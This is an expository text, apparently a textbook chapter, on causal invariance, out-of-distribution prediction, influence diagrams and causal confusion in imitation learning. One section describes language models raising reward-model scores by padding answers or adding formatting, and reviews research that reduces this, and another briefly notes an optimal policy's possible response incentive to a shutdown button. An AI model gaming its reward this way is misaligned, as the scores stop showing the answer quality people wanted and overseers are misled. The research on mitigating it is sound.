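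Vlontzos and colleagues' method checks a model after training. It replaces one feature's values with those from a reference environment and measures how much the predictions change. If the size of this change varies between environments, the method flags the feature as spurious. For linear models, the score depends only on how the feature's own distribution varies, so the method detects any feature whose distribution shifts. As they acknowledge, it would wrongly flag a true cause, such as exposure, if one hospital's patients were more exposed.

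Invariant risk minimisation needs more training environments when more features have a relationship with the label that varies between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some hidden features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and d others do not. The data are a mixture of all these features. If the mixture and the predictor are linear, invariant risk minimisation finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features.

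Some features have a relationship with the label that varies between environments. When there are no more environments than varying features, these features can be combined so that the combination has the same relationship with the label in every environment. Matching E environments imposes E conditions, and there are at least E weights to choose. A predictor that uses only varying features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. An image may have thousands of varying features, but few data sets have thousands of environments.

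The original guarantee was also for linear models. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises it as requiring a linear Φ, a linear w and sufficiently diverse training environments. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data, but behave like a model from standard training in environments far enough from the training ones. If the varying features' relationship with the label is reversed in those environments, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

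A flexible predictor can follow one rule near the training data and another elsewhere, and the penalty is calculated only on the training data. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Still, a low penalty doesn't guarantee stability, even with unlimited data from each training environment.

A predictor can satisfy the invariance condition without being useful. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a case in which the training environments favour an invariant predictor that does no better in the worst case than always predicting zero.

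### Why the direction of causation matters

Sometimes the developer knows which feature should not matter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if changing Z, and everything in the input that Z affects, would not change the prediction. A data set usually contains only one version of each input, so nobody can check this directly. But d-separation shows which independences such a predictor must satisfy, and these depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

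First, suppose that doctors write notes about patients and a model predicts severity from the notes. Severity affects what the doctors write, so the label causes the input. One hospital receives sicker patients and also uses a longer template. The path from the clinical content to the template is

content ← severity ← referral → template

This path is open unless severity is known. A model that uses only the clinical content should therefore give the same distribution of predictions for both templates among equally sick patients. Its predictions should still be higher overall at the hospital with sicker patients. Forcing the two hospitals' overall predictions to match would remove information about severity.

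Now suppose that teachers grade essays and a model predicts the grade. The content affects the grade, so the input causes the label. At one school, pupils type their essays and the teachers grade generously. The path is

content → grade ← school → typing

The grade is a collider, so the independences are reversed. A model that reads only the content should have the same distribution of predictions for typed and handwritten essays overall. Among essays with the same grade, typed ones tend to have weaker content because their graders were generous, so the model's predictions for them should tend to be lower.

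Developers can enforce either independence by adding a penalty to the training loss, but they have to know which one applies. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, list three possible conditions for a representation φ of the input:

| Causal structure | Condition to enforce |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | φ is independent of E given Y |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden variable affects the input | Y is independent of E given φ |
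| A hidden variable affects both the label and other parts of the input | φ is independent of E |

The proposed method learns which condition applies. During training, it measures how strongly the representation violates each condition and gradually shifts the weight to the least violated one. The idea is that only the right condition is compatible with good predictions. The method works only if the environments differ in enough ways to tell the structures apart, and it assumes that one of the three structures is correct.

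### Length and format in reward models

Reward models are an example of what can go wrong when developers remove a spurious feature without drawing the graph. A reward model predicts how much people will like a language model's answers. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned that long answers or answers with many headings and lists tend to be preferred, the language model can raise its score by adding padding or formatting.

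Let Y be a person's rating of an answer, Q its quality and L its length. Writers who make more effort (U) produce answers that are both better and longer. The reward model can detect quality only roughly, through a measure M. An invented set of equations is

Q = U + e, L = U + e, M = Q + e, Y = Q + e

with U and the noise terms all independent standard normal variables. The graph has the paths L ← U → Q → Y and M ← Q → Y. Length has no effect on the rating but helps predict it, because it gives information about effort.

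Training the language model against the reward changes what determines an answer's length, which adds an arrow from E to L. If the reward model ignores length, the path E → L ← U → Q → Y is blocked at L, a collider, so M alone is a stable set. Using length as an input to the reward model opens the path. The table compares four ways of training the reward model, before and after the language model starts padding every answer by 3 units.

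| Training method | Reward formula | Error before padding | Error after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6M + 0.2L | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| Use only M | 0.67M | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Make the reward independent of L | 0.6M − 0.3L | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| Make it independent of L given Y | 0.67M − 0.13L | 1.79 | 1.95 |

Making the reward independent of length gives the worst predictions. Good answers are longer in these data, so the only way to make the average reward equal for long and short answers is to penalise length. This would reward the language model for writing answers that are too short.

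Independence would be the right condition if quality and length were unrelated and long answers won only because they happened to go to generous raters. The graph would then be the same as for the typed essays. A third possibility is that people like long answers, so the graph has an arrow from L to Y. Length is then a direct cause of the rating, and comparing environments gives no reason to drop it. The developers have to decide for themselves whether to reward length, because checking for stability doesn't show whether people have a good reason for their preference.

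Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to reward models. They group answers by length and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions, either overall or separately for preferred and rejected answers. These two penalties correspond to the last two rows of the table, so whether they help depends on why length and preference are related.

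A developer can also change the training data. In *RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) draw a graph in which preference depends on how well an answer fits the prompt, while artifacts such as length and format depend on the answer alone. They add comparisons that include answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the given prompt beats one written for another, and two answers written for other prompts tie. Long, neatly formatted answers now often lose because they are irrelevant, which weakens the link between these artifacts and winning without penalising length itself.

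This raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with each reward model, and the language model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. These gains may not come entirely from weaker reliance on length and format, because the new comparisons also gave the reward model more training data and more practice at judging relevance.

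## How causal features have performed on real data

If the theory carries over to practice, a model that uses only causes of the target should predict more accurately in a new environment than a model that uses every feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks using real data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, the models that used all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in the training environments and new ones.

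### Sorting features into causes and effects

Nobody knows the true causal graph for such data. Nastl and Hardt therefore consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features of each task into overlapping groups:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
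- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they affect it.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are different racial groups. The causal features are education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal. So is health insurance, because the cost of treating diabetes gives people a reason to get it.

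The table shows how many features each group contained in six of the tasks.

| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

The causal group is deliberately strict and probably omits some real parents of the target. The arguably causal group should contain most of the parents in the data, along with some features that are not parents.

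### What the comparison found

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They used tree-based methods such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for distribution shift, and causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation. They tuned each method on held-out data from the training environments and measured its accuracy in the new environment.

The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error. The choice of features mattered much more in some tasks than in others. For income, accuracy in the new environment ranged from roughly 60% to 80%. For diabetes, it ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, because most people don't have diabetes and a model that always predicts "no" is already right most of the time.

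In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than give the most common answer, so the loss of accuracy between environments is a poor measure of reliability by itself. In the hospital deaths task, the models with only causal features lost less accuracy than those with the full set, but only because the causal-feature models gave the same answer for everyone. In seven other comparisons, the models with the full set lost significantly less accuracy than those with only causal features. The losses with the full set and with the arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

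Nastl and Hardt also tested five methods designed to find invariance during training, including invariant risk minimisation, on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. They cite two earlier comparisons, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on images and by Gardner and colleagues on tabular data, in which no method designed for new environments consistently beat standard training.

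Algorithms that search for causes usually found none. Invariant causal prediction found at least one cause in one of the six tasks it was tested on, and the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from independence tests, found some in four of 14. For unemployment, the PC algorithm selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause of it.

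### Why the theory and the results can both be right

Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, though they do not dispute the theory itself. The guarantee for causal features applies to the worst case over shifts of any size, and it holds only if the table includes every parent of the target and the target's own equation stays the same.

The shifts may have been too mild for the worst case to matter. In the infection example, using the unstable marker lowers the error until the laboratories' calibrations differ by more than 1.22. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy in the new environment only when the shift was strong.

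They also suggest a case in which using every feature is right. If two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the full set of features is stable and the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the other. Accuracy can hide a shift even when those chances change. For example, if the chance of diabetes for some kind of patient rises from 10% to 30%, "no" is still the most accurate prediction.

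Missing parents of the target could explain why anti-causal features helped. In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, models trained on those features alone did about as well in the training environments as always predicting the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

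The infection example shows how this can happen. Suppose nobody records exposure (C), so household crowding (G) is the only recorded cause, and an outbreak near the second hospital raises everyone's exposure by c. Predicting severity from crowding alone gives a mean squared error of 2 + c². Adding fever (A) changes the formula to ⅓G + ⅔A and lowers the error to 2/3 + c²/9. Fever partly reflects the outbreak and crowding does not, so including fever, an effect of severity, makes the prediction both more accurate and less sensitive to this shift.

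The target's equation may also differ between environments. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. The graph then has an arrow from the environment into the target, so no set of features is stable.

Some features are probably in the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt tested how much this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets in each task. Apart from a few exceptions in one task, none of these sets clearly beat the full set in the new environment. This is good evidence that no single feature is very harmful, because many random subsets would have left it out. It is weaker evidence against a group of harmful features in a table with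 many features, because 500 subsets are a tiny fraction of those possible.

The exceptions came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so including a causal feature seems to have made the predictions worse. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but some skills may have been harder for students in the new environment, perhaps because their schools had taught those skills less thoroughly.

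The study tested prediction from causes alone, which in theory is not the best choice when only some mechanisms shift. In the infection example, if only the marker's calibration changes, the best stable set includes fever. Building the corresponding set for diabetes would require knowing which features' mechanisms differ between the groups. The causal features also contained less information to begin with, and Wan and Liu's simulations had already shown that omitting a needed variable usually does more harm than including an unneeded one.

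### Shifts in hidden causes

*When Shifts Happen* (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of larger feature sets to hidden confounding, where unobserved variables affect both the features and the target. If the distribution of such a variable changes, so does the relationship between the features and the target.

A formula from Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, makes the reason clear. With a hidden variable Z that takes a few values z, it is

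P(Y | X) = Σ P(z | X) · P(Y | X, z)

Even if the second factor is the same everywhere, the average changes when Z becomes more common in the new environment, because the weights P(z | X) change. A predictor that uses all the observed causes is then still unstable.

Abbavaram and colleagues argue that features that are neither causes nor effects of the target can help by acting as proxies for the hidden variable. An adapted version of the recovery example shows this. Frailty (H) lengthens both an operation (X) and the recovery from it (Y), and a longer operation also lengthens the recovery, so X = H + e and Y = X + H + e. Each walking test gives a separate rough measure of frailty, W = H + e. In training, frailty and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Patients at the new hospital are frailer by c on average.

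| Known variables | Prediction of recovery time | Error | c = 0 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 3X/2 | 1.5 + c²/4 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Operation, one walking test | X + (X + W)/3 | 4/3 + c²/9 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Operation, two walking tests | X + (X + W₁ + W₂)/4 | 1.25 + c²/16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The walking tests have no effect on recovery, so a rule that kept only causes would drop them. Including them lowers the error at every c, although none of the three sets is stable. With more tests, the predictor would estimate frailty more accurately, and the operation and frailty together are a stable set.

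As in the original recovery example, this advantage can disappear if the walking course changes instead of the patients.

### How strong the evidence for hidden causes is

Abbavaram and colleagues trained five kinds of model on tasks from Nastl and Hardt's study, using the same groups of features. The table gives their average accuracy (%) in new environments.

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
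|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Standard neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx (penalises differences in loss between environments) | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

For XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features adds 6.8 percentage points, and the remaining features add only 0.3. For three of the other models, the remaining features slightly lower the average. Most of the gain therefore comes from features that may be causes of the target. Some of it could come from proxies for hidden variables, but it could also come from ordinary parents that the strict causal group left out.

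The low scores for invariant risk minimisation are also hard to interpret. In a 2025 version of the paper, the method's average accuracy on diabetes was about 43% even in the training environments, where always answering "no" would be right about 87% of the time. Training had evidently failed in some runs, so the result is weak evidence about whether invariant features are useful. XGBoost may also do well for reasons unrelated to hidden causes. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it handles missing values and can select features.

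As evidence of hidden confounding, the 2025 version reported that four distributions changed between environments in every task examined: those of the features, the target, the features given the target, and the target given the features. But all four can change without a hidden variable. In the infection example with every variable recorded, this would happen if the second hospital had both an outbreak, which raises exposure, and a differently calibrated laboratory. The outbreak would change the distributions of the features and of severity, and the calibration would change the distribution of each given the other.

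Some of the measurements are also impossible. The change in the target given the features is the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | X), which measures how much learning the environment E reduces uncertainty about the target Y once the features X are known. A yes-or-no target has at most one bit of uncertainty, so this quantity cannot exceed 1, but the values in the 2025 version are between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of its eight tasks.

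The other three estimates imply much smaller values, because the four quantities must satisfy

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For diabetes, the right side is 0.048 + 0.032 − 0.022 = 0.058, while the reported left side is 2.132. Across the eight tasks, the right side ranges from 0.02 to 0.42 and is below 0.1 in five. If these estimates are roughly correct, the relationship between the features and the target changed only a little in most of the tasks, which would support mild shifts as the explanation.

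The choice of software may have contributed to the error. The estimates came from the *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox*, which is mainly for continuous variables, but the targets and environments here are categorical. Mixed data need different methods, such as the one for one discrete and one continuous variable in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014).

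The main theorem also has a problem. According to the theorem, when a shifting hidden variable affects both the features and the target, a prediction's information about the target equals the information the features give within each environment, minus whatever the predictor fails to use. Abbavaram and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each value of the hidden variable instead of looking for invariant ones.

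The proof uses d-separation to compare amounts of information, but d-separation only shows whether information can pass between two variables, not how much. If the features cause the target, the target is a collider between the features and the hidden variable. The proof uses this to justify the inequality I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E). It also uses the inequality I(Y; E | X) ≤ I(Y; E), on the grounds that knowing the features blocks one of the paths from the environment to the target. By the identity above, both inequalities can hold only if both are equalities.

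In the recovery example, suppose frailty varies among patients within each hospital, and average frailty also varies between many hospitals, with a variance of 1. The length of the operation then gives 1.29 bits of information about recovery time overall, but 1 bit within a hospital. Under the theorem, the two numbers would be equal.

The case for proxies still holds despite these problems, because it follows from simple examples like the one with the walking tests. But the evidence does not establish that shifts in hidden causes explain the results on the 16 tasks.

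### When a few outcomes from the new environment are known

So far, the model builder has had to choose features without any outcomes from the new environment. If some outcomes are available, they can help with the choice. Kostin and colleagues ask how many are needed before causal knowledge improves predictions.

In the earlier skin-cancer example from Kostin and colleagues, suppose a researcher has plenty of data from one group of patients and a few diagnoses from another group with a different skin tone. One of the two symptoms looks different on different skin, and nobody knows whether the other one does. If it does, only the two causes are stable. Otherwise, adding that symptom to the causes gives a set that is also stable and predicts better. Causal knowledge therefore narrows the 16 possible feature sets to two candidates. Kostin and colleagues add the full set as a third, because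 it may predict best if the shift is small.

The researcher fits one model per candidate set on the large group and uses the diagnoses from the new group to choose between them. How hard this is depends on the margin, which is the difference in error between a candidate and the best candidate in the new group. Up to a constant factor, the new outcomes are enough if

smallest margin ≥ log(number of candidate sets) / n

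where n is the number of outcomes from the new group. The result is for linear regression. It also requires that the original data set be large, that the best candidate predict nearly as well as any linear model could, and that n exceed a minimum that grows with the number of features.

Suppose the second symptom is stable and the other variables shift by t. The margin between the best stable set and the full set is then |t²/9 − 1/6|, from the errors given earlier. The margin is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.06 at t = 1, so by this condition the smaller shift requires 15 times as many diagnoses. The number of candidates matters less because the requirement grows with its logarithm. Going from two candidates to 1,024 multiplies the requirement by ten.

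A margin of order 1/n is surprisingly small, since the error of an average usually shrinks only as 1/√n. The margin can be this small because two models with nearly equal errors, one of them close to the best possible, must make similar predictions. Their errors then share much of their random variation, which cancels in the comparison. For a margin Δ, the remaining noise is roughly √(Δ/n), which is smaller than Δ once n exceeds 1/Δ.

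To take advantage of this, Kostin and colleagues use a procedure with two stages:

1. Fit a model to half of the new outcomes alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its own uncertainty. If no candidate remains, use this model.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average and discard those that are too far from it. Repeat until the set of candidates stops changing or none is left. In the first case, use the average. In the second, use the candidate that was closest to it.

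The first stage protects against negative transfer, which means predicting worse with the old data than without them.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. With two candidates and unlimited data from the original group, if n is below a constant divided by Δ, any method that picks one of them has a fixed chance of picking the worse one in some cases. Methods that combine the candidates can still have an excess error of at least Δ/8. The loss is modest when the margin is small, since the two candidates then have similar errors. It is an open question whether the logarithm is necessary with many candidates.

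In simulations of the skin-cancer example, the procedure chose the full model when the shift was small and the model with the stable symptom when the shift was large. At intermediate shifts, four outcomes were too few to rule out the bad candidates, so the procedure's errors rose above those of the model with the stable symptom. Using eight outcomes reduced this problem considerably.

They also tested the procedure on real measurements and think the results support the theory. One data set came from the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues had used. The candidates were the sets of variables that passed an invariance test in three environments with 10,000 measurements each. In the new environment, one of the tunnel's settings was changed strongly.

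The other data set recorded the activity of ten genes in human cells, and the task was to predict one gene from the other nine. No subset of the nine passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured variables affect these genes, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 subsets as candidates. Any benefit on this data set came from using the new outcomes to choose between models, since there was no causal knowledge to narrow the choice.

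### Which shifts could favour a causal selection

The environments in the diabetes task are groups of people, which may differ slightly in many ways at once. An analyst therefore has little reason to suspect any one feature, and selecting only causal features discards a lot of information to guard against changes that may be small. Causal selection is more useful when one known mechanism changes a great deal, as in the light tunnel.

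Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks of this second kind. One is the earlier pneumonia example, in which a model trained on hospital patients predicts deaths among people outside the hospital, where those with asthma do not get intensive care. The other is predicting deaths in a hospital that has replaced its record system, which may change the features that describe patients even if their illnesses stay the same. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals and on images of urban and non-urban scenes.

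As the bike-rental data showed, a smaller set of variables does not always have the lower average error, even when the change is large and identifiable. The choice is closer for Pike's intensive-care models, where dropping the timing features would have reduced accuracy somewhat at the first institution and probably little or not at all elsewhere.

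## Which observations a learned decision-maker needs

A prediction is a kind of decision. A doctor who estimates the severity of a patient's illness chooses a number, and the consequence is the size of the error. Adding the choice and its consequence to a causal graph produces an influence diagram, in which d-separation shows which observations can help a decision-maker choose well.

### Adding decisions and utilities to the graph

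An influence diagram has three kinds of node:

- **Chance nodes** are ordinary variables.
- **Decision nodes** are choices. The arrows into a decision come from the observations available at the time.
- **Utility nodes** are numbers that the decision-maker tries to make as large as possible on average.

A policy is a rule for making a decision based on its observations. A decision node has no equation until someone picks a policy, so an analyst can add or remove an observation without changing the rest of the model.

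Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical case, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility is the accuracy of the prediction, which gives

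race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

with two more arrows, from high school and gender into the predicted grade.

### The criterion for a single decision

An observation X of a decision D is requisite if, given D and D's other observations, X is d-connected to a utility that D can affect. Otherwise, X is nonrequisite, and at least one optimal policy ignores it.

To test whether gender is requisite, we treat the high school and the predicted grade as known. Gender's only arrow goes into the predicted grade, so there are two paths to check. Knowing the predicted grade blocks the path gender → predicted grade → accuracy. It also opens the collider in gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, but knowing the high school blocks that path at the next step. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite, because nothing blocks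 high school → education → grade → accuracy.

When the decision is a prediction and the utility is its accuracy, an observation is requisite if and only if it is d-connected to the target given the other observations. So if the predictor observes every other variable in the graph, the requisite observations are the target's Markov boundary.

Several researchers had already proved that a decision-maker can safely ignore nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that every requisite observation improves the best achievable utility for some choice of the probabilities. This doesn't follow from the completeness of d-separation, because an observation can carry information about a utility without changing which decision is best. In the earlier example, a patient's age affects only how widely severity varies, so knowing the age would not change the best guess.

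The proof constructs a case where the observation matters. If the open path has no colliders, the observation can be a copy of a coin flip that the decision-maker has to guess. For a path with a collider, suppose Z and V are fair coin flips, W records whether they differ, and the decision-maker earns a point for guessing V correctly. Seeing only W or only Z leaves the chance of success at 50%, but seeing both raises it to 100%.

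### Value of information

A variable's value of information is the increase in the best achievable utility when the decision-maker can observe it. Suppose the doctor's utility is minus the squared error, and the doctor already knows exposure, fever and the marker. Observing kidney function as well lowers the smallest achievable expected squared error from 0.4 to 1/3, so its value of information is about 0.07.

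The same test works for variables that the decision-maker can't currently observe. An analyst draws an arrow from the variable to the decision and checks whether the new observation is requisite. The variable must not be an effect of the decision, since the new arrow would then create a loop.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The best recommendation depends on physical activity, but the system observes only a step count and a walking distance estimated from that count. Physical activity has value of information even though the system cannot measure it. The step count is useful as a proxy. The distance estimate adds nothing to the step count, though it would be useful if the step count were missing.

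### Value of information and response incentives

A decision can depend on a variable that the decision-maker never sees. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. To check whether a graph allows a response incentive, we delete the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision and see whether we can still follow arrows from the variable to the decision.

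In the university example, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive. But race has no value of information, because it adds no information about the grade once the predictor knows the school.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the applicants are split evenly between two racial groups. Students average a grade of 80 at one school and 60 at the other. In the first group, 90% attended the school with the higher average, compared with 50% in the second. The last column of the table gives the increase in mean squared error relative to a predictor that takes the school as an input.

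| Inputs | Best prediction | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, high school | 80 or 60, by school | none | yes | 0 |
| Gender | 74 for everyone | positive | no | 84 |
| Gender, race | 78 or 70, by race | positive | yes | 68 |

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if their race had been different and everything race affects had changed accordingly. Everitt and colleagues prove that race has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy violates this requirement. In this example, removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive but also leaves the university unable to distinguish between applicants.

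Race then has value of information, so a later change to the inputs could cause a problem. If someone added postcode as an input and it was related to race, an accurate predictor would use the postcode.

In other cases a response incentive is desirable. A designer may want a system to respond to its shutdown button, and would worry if the graph showed that an optimal policy could ignore the button. However, the graph shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

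### Several decisions

When there are several decisions, a later one can undo or pass on the effects of an earlier one. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, prove a complete criterion for soluble graphs. A graph is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the decision-maker can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. This is always possible if the decision-maker remembers all its past observations and choices, and sometimes possible even if it forgets some of them.

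The criterion is to delete the arrows from nonrequisite observations, one at a time, until no nonrequisite observations are left. Deleting one arrow can make another observation nonrequisite, but the final graph doesn't depend on the order. Observing a chance variable is valuable for some choice of the probabilities if and only if its arrow to the decision remains in the final graph.

The proof is harder for more than one decision than for a single decision because a later decision may make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose two players on a team have to name a target cup, and both can see which one it is. The second player can name it alone, so it doesn't matter whether the first player sees it.

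The proof avoids this by giving the second player another task. In a simplified version, two cups each cover a coin. The first player lifts one cup, and the second player sees which cup it was and how its coin landed. The second player then names a cup and says whether its coin shows heads or tails. The team scores one point if the named cup is the target and another if the second player is right about the coin.

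If the first player sees the target and lifts that cup, the team always scores 2 points. If the first player can't see the target, they lift the right cup half the time. When they lift the wrong cup, the second player does best by naming the target and guessing its coin, which scores 1.5 points on average. The team's overall average is then 1.75, so letting the first player see the target raises the average by 0.25. Van Merwijk and colleagues link many such tasks in a tree to handle any number of decisions.

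Their result does not cover remembering past decisions. The graphical test can classify a past decision as requisite even when the decision-maker could have fixed it in advance and so does not need to look it up.

Graphs that are not soluble are only partly understood. For example, suppose one player sees a coin and writes a note, and a second player sees only the note and has to say which side the coin shows. The note can raise the chance of success from 50% to 100%, but only if the second player knows whether the first writes what the coin shows or the opposite.

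In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published conditions under which a decision-maker can ignore an observation in such graphs. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) shows that one of these conditions is necessary in a broad class of graphs. If that condition fails for every observation in a graph that also passes the basic single-decision tests, then each observation is valuable in some decision problem with that graph.

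They left open whether the other conditions are necessary. This is hard to settle because decisions can encode information that later decisions use. In one of their examples, two decisions together encode the value of a variable, so the decision-maker can infer that value at a third decision without observing the variable. A construction meant to show that the variable is worth observing then fails.

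### Causal confusion in imitation learning

All these criteria are about optimal policies, but a network trained on a limited set of examples may rely on an observation that an optimal policy would ignore. This is a known problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the network can see a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the expert's braking well in the recordings but fails on the road. An otherwise identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

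The misleading path is

light now ← braking just before ← pedestrian just before → pedestrian now → expert brakes now

This path stays open until the network can reliably find pedestrians in an image, which is much harder than noticing a light. If the network recognised pedestrians perfectly, knowing whether one is there now would block the path and make the light useless.

The light can predict braking very accurately in the recordings. Suppose an expert brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 400, and braking in one frame turns the light on in the next. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.5% of the time. When this policy controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes and the light never turns on.

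Handing control to the network changes the environment, E. Past braking now comes from the network instead of the expert, so E has an arrow into past braking. Using the light as an input opens the path from E through past braking and the earlier pedestrian to what the expert would do now. That path stays closed if the network uses only the pedestrian.

### Experiments on causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks, including driving an underpowered car up a hill, moving a one-legged robot and playing the video game Pong. They trained two networks on the same demonstrations. One saw the expert's previous action along with the usual observations. For the other, they replaced the previous action with random noise or, in the video games, left it out.

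The network trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the network given the previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, this second network predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played, so choosing a network by its accuracy on recordings would have picked the worse one.

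In an earlier experiment, Dequan Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in a realistic video game, with and without the car's recent positions as input. They measured prediction error by perplexity, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the expert's actual actions.

| Input | Prediction error on recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
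| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic settings. The results are consistent with causal confusion, but the collision counts varied a lot, and the experiment didn't isolate the previous action as the cause. The five simulated tasks are better evidence about the cause, because the two networks in those tasks differed only in whether they received the previous action as input.

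### Finding out which observations the expert used

The demonstrations may not be enough to show which observations caused the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues therefore collect new information in two stages. They first train a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the observations, with a list of the included observations as an extra input. They then choose a subset in one of two ways:

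- They let the network act with different subsets and see which observations go with higher total rewards.
- They ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

With n observations there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try one by one. The method instead fits a linear model in which each observation contributes separately to the reward or to agreement with the expert.

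On the hill and robot tasks, tens of attempts at acting with different subsets were enough to identify the correct observations and bring performance close to that of the network without the previous action. This approach also helped in all three video games, but asking the expert did not work there. The method needs each input to represent a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill task's variables together in the inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions.

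Later methods get the missing information from other sources. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable. This assumption allows the method to learn from recordings alone, without acting in the environment, but limits it to this form of the problem.

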